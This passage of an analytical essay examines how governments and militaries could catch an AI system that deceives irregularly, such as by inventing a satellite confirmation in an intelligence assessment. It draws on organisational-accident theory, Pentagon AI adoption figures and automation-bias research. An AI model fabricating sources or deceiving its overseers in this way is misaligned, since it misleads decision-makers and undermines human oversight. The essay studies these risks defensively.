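These claims may be compatible, since a report can make a threat seem more plausible in many discussions without being the sole reason for any purchase. The officials' denial also came from organisations with a stake in the answer, though Specter's figure of billions remained an allegation.

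People also disagreed about who was responsible. Intelligence sources mostly blamed a handful of officers who prepared the reports. Three former directors insisted they could not have known the agents were under Soviet control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*. The inspector general held 12 officers responsible, but 11 had already retired. Deutch reprimanded the twelfth and said he would have dismissed two of the others. He also set up an independent process to tell readers more about sensitive human sources.

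Soviet intelligence deceived the CIA to make the Soviet Union look strong, so someone could in principle have noticed the common purpose behind the false reports. An inconsistent AI deceiver's falsehoods would be more random, which would make them less likely to add up to a distorted picture but would also leave investigators with no common purpose to look for. The cases are similar in how the recipients behaved, because the CIA kept using a source that was often right despite having reasons to doubt it, and those doubts did not reach senior officials.

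### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether organisations can prevent this kind of failure. The pessimistic side begins with Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw and operators can't see at the time. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene.

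On this theory, extra safety devices can add risk as well as reduce it, because each one adds connections that can fail and can make people more willing to take risks. Scott Sagan tested the idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. The pilots believed that a war had started, but an officer stopped the planes by driving onto the runway.

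A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which seemed to avoid disasters despite difficult conditions. Their work with the psychologist Karl Weick and others became known as high-reliability research. The researchers attributed the good records to leaders who put safety first, constant training, overlapping checks, authority for junior staff and an unusual interest in small failures. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking person on deck can stop flight operations without asking a superior. Weick tells of a sailor who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a formal commendation.

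The pessimists reply that the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky or less complex than nuclear command. Aircraft carriers also get feedback every day, whereas nobody can practise a real nuclear crisis. Sagan adds that organisations may not learn from their failures because they hide or reinterpret them to avoid blame. The high-reliability researchers answer that they never promised perfect safety and wanted to explain how some organisations do far better than others. They also complain that Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because its defenders can count any accident as support and, if none happens, say that one is still to come.

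Sagan sees the planes on the runway as evidence of how close the system came to disaster, while an optimist could look at the same near miss and see the officer in the car as evidence that people can correct a system when its devices fail. The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't settle the matter either. If each year were an independent trial, nearly 80 years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 4%. A risk of 1% a year would easily fit that record and would still be alarming.

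Normal-accident theory predicts that if an AI system deceives irregularly, one of its false statements will sooner or later coincide with a real military movement, a broken connection and a short deadline. More training for analysts would not prevent this. Loosening the coupling would be more useful, for instance by not letting an AI system's assessment trigger a military step automatically. High-reliability research predicts that an institution can become good at catching false statements if it treats each one as a warning, even if it did no harm.

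The evidence supports each theory for a different part of the problem. Staff who see an AI system's output every day get regular practice and can check many of its claims, much like an aircraft carrier crew. Critical decisions are rare and rushed, much like the situations in which Sagan found near misses. A government would probably do best to learn from routine outputs while assuming that its staff will miss something in a crisis.

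### What harmless episodes teach

Only a little of NASA's confidence after each safe flight was reasonable. A short run of good results is weak evidence, as it is with clean reruns of an AI system. Suppose a manager thinks an anomaly is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 5% chance of disaster each time it occurs. Ten occurrences without a disaster would lower the probability that the anomaly is dangerous only from 50% to 37%.

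Harmless AI falsehoods justify even less confidence than eroded O-rings that held, because those O-rings had at least been through a real launch. When an AI system invents a source in a routine summary and nobody is hurt, it is usually because nothing important depended on the summary. That outcome is almost no evidence of what would happen if the same kind of falsehood turned up in a crisis.

Institutions may nonetheless become more tolerant with every harmless case, which would change the earlier calculation, where the share of catches heeded stayed constant. An institution that always heeds one catch in ten has a 65% chance of having changed after ten catches and an 88% chance after 20. If it instead has a 30% chance of heeding the first catch, but each one it ignores halves its chance of heeding the next, its chance of having changed is only 49% after ten catches, and further catches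 add almost nothing. If it ignores the first three, the chance that it will ever respond is about 7%.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the response to the first few catches may matter more than how many catches follow. A high-reliability organisation would aim for the opposite pattern, in which every ignored catch makes the next one harder to ignore. It could do this simply by agreeing in advance to remove the AI system from crisis reporting after, say, a third fabricated source within a year, until a red team has retested it. Mulloy's launch constraint looked like such a rule, but he could waive it himself.

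### Authority to stop and the cost of delay

An agreed limit helps only if somebody can enforce it. The sailor who lost a tool could interrupt flights at once, whereas Boisjoly could only write memos and argue, and the safety staff who might have supported him were not on the call.

Delay was also expensive at NASA, which had promised a busy schedule, and the cost was much easier to see than the risk. In a military crisis, a delay really can be dangerous, so it would be wrong to say that doubt should always stop an order. Let *f* be the probability that the warning is false, *H* the harm of a needless attack, and *D* the extra harm of waiting if the warning is true. Waiting to check is better when

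$$fH>(1-f)D$$

If there is a 20% chance that the warning is false, a government should wait unless the delay would do more than a quarter as much harm as a needless war. Retrieving a satellite image might take one of the 48 hours, and that delay would have to be extraordinarily harmful to justify skipping the check.

The formula also shows how extreme a reversed burden of proof can be. If advisers will wait only when an objector can show that the warning is 95% likely to be false, their rule makes sense only if *D* is 19 times *H*, that is, if a short delay in a real attack would be 19 times worse than starting a war by mistake. Few advisers would defend that ratio if someone stated it plainly, but telling an objector to "prove that it's wrong" can amount to the same thing.

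### Pressure on dissenters

An official with formal authority to object may still stay silent if she expects to be fired for it. Two dismissals in the United States in 2025 followed intelligence findings that the president disliked, but the reasons for both are disputed.

In April 2025, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked an 18th-century law to deport alleged gang members. The assessment became public in early May. About a week later, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

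Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and officials accused Collins of bias against the administration. Democrats in Congress saw the dismissals as punishment for an inconvenient judgement. The New York Times reported emails in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, asked for some rewriting so that the document could not be used against her or the president. The council kept its main conclusion. The emails are good evidence of pressure to change the text, but they don't prove why Collins lost his job.

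In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, a preliminary assessment by the agency had leaked. It suggested that American air strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump insisted that the strikes had obliterated it. The official reason for the dismissal was a loss of confidence. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test. The administration had complained that the assessment was early, low in confidence and leaked, so its anger may not have been only about the conclusion. Hegseth removed other senior officers at about the same time.

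A leader may sincerely, and sometimes rightly, believe that an analyst is biased. But colleagues see only an unwelcome finding followed by a dismissal, and the next analyst who doubts a warning may keep quiet. The effect would be strongest if the AI system's false warning supported something the government already wanted to do, since correcting it would then look like opposing the policy.

American law gives intelligence staff some protection. A 2012 presidential directive, PPD-19, prohibits reprisals against those who report wrongdoing through approved channels, and the intelligence reform act of 2004 requires someone to be available to analysts who think a report has been politicised. Neither gives much protection to an agency head, whom the president or a cabinet secretary can usually remove. Honest disagreement about whether a neighbour is preparing to attack also doesn't normally count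 as reporting wrongdoing. An analyst would be safer if the rules required her to compare every claim about a satellite image with the log, because she could then expose the false sentence without accusing anyone or volunteering an objection.

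## What growing dependence on AI does to the checkers

An analyst can check a claim against the log only if she has time to read the log and still knows what genuine satellite reporting looks like. The calculations so far mostly assume that checkers stay as good as they were at first. If a government hands much of its daily work to AI, its checkers may have more to read and less practice in judging it, and they may get used to accepting the system's output.

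### How far the Pentagon relied on AI by late 2026

The fullest public figures come from the US Department of Defense, which opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, in December 2025. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes a senior official who said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. In January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher total a day after Harper's figure, so officials were probably counting different things.

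Either number is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments adopt AI slowly, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for thinking its models are unlikely to sabotage government decisions. But opening a chatbot doesn't mean relying on it for a war warning. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes early users writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages, while some officials doubted that the results were reliable. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes a more consequential use, producing reports for Congress. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, an adviser at the software company Workday says the department has concentrated on administrative tasks and kept AI agents away from operational decisions.

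Heavy use of AI for paperwork could help the checkers. In the earlier calculation, having ten times as many routine outputs for each critical decision raised the chance that someone catches a deception and is heeded before a catastrophic decision from 81% to 98%. A department that produces millions of AI-written memos has many harmless chances to discover that a model makes things up. But the officers who read warnings still have to hear about the false reference a clerk finds in a memo, and knowing about it helps them only if their own system has the same fault.

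The Pentagon also plans to use AI for much more than paperwork. The official whom Harper quotes said the Pentagon would put the newest models on its secret and top-secret networks. More than 100,000 personnel already use the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, about 360 a day, with AI helping to sort through potential targets.

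Intelligence agencies publish much less about their analysts' use of AI, so the American defence figures can't show how close any government is to the nightly assessment in the example. Other armed forces are at least moving in that direction. In its first defence policy on AI, from 2024, Japan expects the technology to help commanders make decisions and insists that humans stay involved.

### What human review the rules require

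In 2023, the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said there was "always a human responsible for the use of force". The rules on nuclear weapons are similar. AI Frontiers cites a section of the 2025 defence authorisation act that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

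These rules would all permit the strike in the false-warning example, because a human gives the order and humans approve every step before it. The rules specify who decides, but not who has to check the sentence about the warheads.

A human signature can therefore give a false sense of safety. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. In their framework, an overseer must understand enough to recognise a failure and have enough control to stop it, and her organisation must explicitly assign her the task. An adviser who approves a two-page summary without access to the log has the responsibility but little means of preventing harm.

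The Pentagon has also struggled to staff the office that oversees its responsible use of AI. In October 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). By April, 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete. A council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

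The vacancies show that AI use has grown much faster than the staff who are supposed to guide it. They aren't evidence that falsehoods are getting through, because that office mainly develops policy and nobody expects it to read individual AI outputs. In 2025 the Pentagon also cut about half of the 94 people in its independent weapons-testing office.

A more direct problem is that AI can let people write reports faster than checkers can read them. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain says that one AI agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 and another cut an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. An officer who did nothing else for eight hours could write 24 such reports at the old speed and 320 at the new one. A checker who needs five minutes for each report could read 96 in that time, enough to cover four writers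 at the old speed but only 30% of one writer's output at the new speed.

If checkers still caught 30% of the falsehoods they read, but read only 30% of routine outputs, they would catch 9% of routine falsehoods. Even if they still read every critical output, the chance that they catch a falsehood and are heeded before the first critical failure would fall from 81% to 57%. This is a worst case, because an institution can use the saved time for something other than more reports. The captain said officials had more time to coordinate their response to events. Managers could also use the saved time for checking.

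### Whether people notice bad advice

Reading more outputs helps little if people accept false ones. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could ask a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to answer certain puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with having no AI, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

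Shaw and Nave then paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This improved their results, but wrong advice still made them less accurate. An intelligence analyst has more at stake than these volunteers. She also has a harder task, because they could have solved every puzzle by reasoning, while she can't tell by reasoning alone whether a satellite took a picture.

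An earlier experiment is closer to inconsistent deception. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a dilemma of this kind. People tended to agree with the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it.

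The question has no agreed answer, so ChatGPT was not stating a falsehood. But the experiment weakens the hope that people will catch erratic systems by noticing their contradictions. People can notice a contradiction only if they see both answers, and each participant saw one. The advisers in the false-warning example would also see only one version of the assessment.

Someone could create the comparison by running the system several times before anyone acts, though this exposes random falsehoods much more reliably than those that the situation produces. Suppose the system invents the satellite check in 20% of runs under that night's conditions. If the first run contains the invention, the chance that at least one of four more runs omits it is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. If the broken archive connection causes the invention in 90% of runs, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

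How much people rely on AI also depends on how familiar they are with it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Many of the Pentagon's users have been using AI for less than two years and may well be among those who know a little. However, the study's participants were members of the public, and the advice was mistaken rather than deceptive.

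The experiment most like the false warning is an unpublished student project with 113 participants, most of whom had no relevant expertise. They went through five simulated crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 25 warning indicators and 105 seconds to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learnt whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI adviser put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

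| Experience before the fifth crisis | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI adviser that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI adviser that had clearly failed once | 9.1% |

This supports the view that an early catch protects an institution, because a single failure removed the effect of the bad advice. But the failure was glaring, and participants learnt the truth at once, whereas an analyst may never find out that a routine summary was false. The groups were also small, so the gap between them amounts to roughly eight people. Nobody received the same advice from a human expert, so some participants may have been deferring to an apparent expert and not to AI in particular.

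None of these experiments involved a system that misled people on its own initiative. Shaw and Nave's chatbot comes close, but the researchers chose when its instructions would make its answers false. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), Valdemar Danry and colleagues studied deliberate falsehood more directly. They had an AI model write deceptive explanations of whether news headlines were true, and collected judgements from 1,192 people. The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and they misled people more than a wrong label alone. People found an explanation less credible when it did not logically support its conclusion. The invented sentence about warheads would pass that test, since crews loading warheads would be a strong reason to expect an attack.

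Organisations usually respond to this problem by warning users that AI can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on plausible but false answers from AI advisers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, although few studies have tested them. This supports telling analysts to ask for the original image whenever the archive connection fails.

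The review also distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its main table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two doubt. If someone follows a false answer, most of this research can't show whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. A government would need to know which of these happened, because training in scepticism won't help an analyst who is already sceptical but has no access to the source.

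Blanchard and colleagues cover research in which showing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources help because they make checking easier. If an assessment includes the phrase "satellite images confirm" but no link to an image, the reader gets an explanation that only looks like a source. Blanchard and colleagues were concerned with errors, but a deceptive AI system might also supply a false reference, so the link has to lead to the original archive.

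### Loss of skill and of experienced staff

Regular use of AI may also weaken people's ability to work without it. The usual example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted its speed measurements, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall that they did not recognise, although a stall alarm was sounding. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report the concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills, but they also blame the many confusing alerts. Automation has made flying much safer overall, but it gives pilots little practice at the difficult moments when they have to take over.

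One crash can't show that pilots' skills had declined. To measure those skills, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. Intelligence analysts would also have more reason to worry about losing this kind of thinking. An analyst who has read AI summaries for years can still read a satellite image, but she may be slower to notice that an expected image is missing.

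*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a Polish study led by Krzysztof Budzyń, compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres introduced AI assistance. Doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients beforehand and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only months. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the decline.

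If analysts lost skill at the same rate, they would catch about a fifth fewer falsehoods. That loss would be modest, but the prevalence effect might reduce the remaining catches by a quarter. Together, the two would lower the catch rate from 30% to about 18% and the chance that a heeded catch comes first from 81% to 69%. Nobody knows whether either reduction applies to intelligence work.

Experience seems to offer some protection against bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time. A manager who looked only at cases where the AI was correct would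 see almost no difference between the groups, and might decide that senior staff weren't worth the extra pay.

### Patriot and Aegis

Skill and trust also depend on what an organisation trains people to do. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the US Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can classify them as friendly or hostile. Operators of either can identify a target by hand, let the system recommend an attack for a human to approve, or let it fire automatically unless someone stops it.

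The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default for the Patriot missile system, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. Critics complained that training consisted of rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died. Some of the engagements took place in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the target, as that mode requires. The Defense Science Board attributed the incidents to a series of human and technical failures, including displays and procedures that did not suit the mission.

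The Navy gave people a larger role. Several trained sailors work on identifying each radar contact, even when Aegis could do it alone, and the Navy warns in its training material that the equipment may malfunction. But in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, which was fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of a possible attack, reported a military plane descending.

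The comparison makes it hard to treat automation bias as a fixed property of people or machines. The Army's doctrine and training encouraged operators to accept what the system showed, while the Navy's encouraged them to form their own view, and both approaches left room for disaster. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, though, because the two systems were used in different wars and Patriot crews had to deal with ballistic missiles in a way that the *Vincennes* crew did not.

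The *Vincennes* disaster suggests that general distrust of an AI system would not protect an intelligence service from its deception. Staff who learn that the system sometimes lies could dismiss a true warning, or fall back on what they already expect, which in a crisis is often an attack. Under a Navy manual from 1991, three years after the disaster, sailors were to assume an aircraft was hostile if time was short and it did not identify itself correctly. Human control doesn't prevent a mistaken attack if the instructions for doubtful cases favour firing.

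### Would leaders defer to AI?

AI Frontiers makes the best case that leaders won't hand nuclear decisions over to AI. Politicians decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they usually trust their own judgement. The essay argues that a leader who would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court nominee would hardly let one decide whether to go to nuclear war, and that an elected leader who proposed it would probably lose office. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear strikes than in conventional war, since nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI procurement requests by China's military found none for nuclear decisions, although published requests might omit the most secret projects.

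The limited evidence on adoption supports this. The Pentagon's figures cover paperwork, intelligence and targeting, and nothing in them suggests that a president has delegated a decision to go to war. By the same argument, some popular worries are unfounded. For example, in a widely reported study from King's College London, language models playing national leaders used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but no government has given a model that role.

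But AI can deceive leaders who don't defer to it. The essay says that leaders won't blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. In the false-warning example, though, the invented sentence helps form that judgement, and it reaches the leader in a report signed by an analyst. A president who would refuse to ask a chatbot about war could still believe that report. The essay also discusses the risk of misperception, noting that leaders of nuclear powers have already reacted to AI-generated images, that groups tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that new missiles could cut decision time to less than ten minutes.

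Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, think officers will give up control without admitting it. In a fast war, sensors and autonomous weapons produce more decisions than people can handle. To clear the backlog, officers might bundle many AI recommendations into one approval, defer to the AI without following the proper procedure, or change the system's settings without permission. All three could happen with the nightly assessment. An adviser could approve 40 claims as one document, an analyst could sign it without opening any source, and an overworked office could set the system to show shorter summaries, which would remove the note about the archive.

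Their best evidence is testimony about Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval. Another said 36,000 targets were still waiting. One officer could approve that many in 200 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Israel's military disputes the account and says analysts must verify targets independently.

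This evidence is about thousands of similar decisions, whereas a head of government with 48 hours has one to make. Hill and Gerras are also writing about battlefields, and they conclude that humans may have to leave some decisions to machines. Their argument is weak as a prediction about presidents but much stronger as one about the analysts and duty officers who brief them, whose work is more like a series of similar decisions. The Iran war and the faster Army reports suggest that the number of those decisions is already growing.

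Other scholars fear an AI form of groupthink, in which a whole institution trusts the same machine's recommendation because nobody wants to break the consensus. GenAI.mil creates some of the conditions for this. More than half of the defence workforce has used the portal, which offered three main families of models, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, as of September 2026. If one model summarises every source, apparent agreement between the sources is weak evidence. Using three competing models would be better if people compared their answers.

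Using a second AI to check the first may help less than it seems. The student who ran the nuclear-crisis experiment also gave the scenarios to two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Neither model launched in the final crisis without an AI adviser. With a previously reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. The samples are tiny and the models obsolete, but the results are a reason to have a checking model judge the sources before it reads the first model's conclusion, as human checkers should.

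*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, voters and soldiers. As AI replaces these people one task at a time, institutions could gradually stop serving those interests, even if no AI ever schemes. In an intelligence service, this would mean that fewer people can do manual checks each year, even though nobody decided to abandon the practice.

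The adoption figures don't confirm that this has begun, because they measure how many people use AI, not how many it has replaced. Ordinary staff turnover could have the same result without any dismissals. If 10% of analysts leave each year and their successors learn the job only with AI, then after five years 59% of the staff will have ever done it by hand, and after ten years 35%. The decline is predictable, so a service can prevent it more easily than a sudden lapse of judgement in a crisis.

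It could, for example, have a small team write the assessment without AI one night a week and compare the result with the system's version. This would rarely catch a deception directly, because with 52 comparisons a year and a model that deceives in one output in 1,000, the team would see a deceptive output about once in 19 years. The exercise would be worth doing mainly because it would keep some analysts able to do the work themselves when they have a reason to doubt the system.
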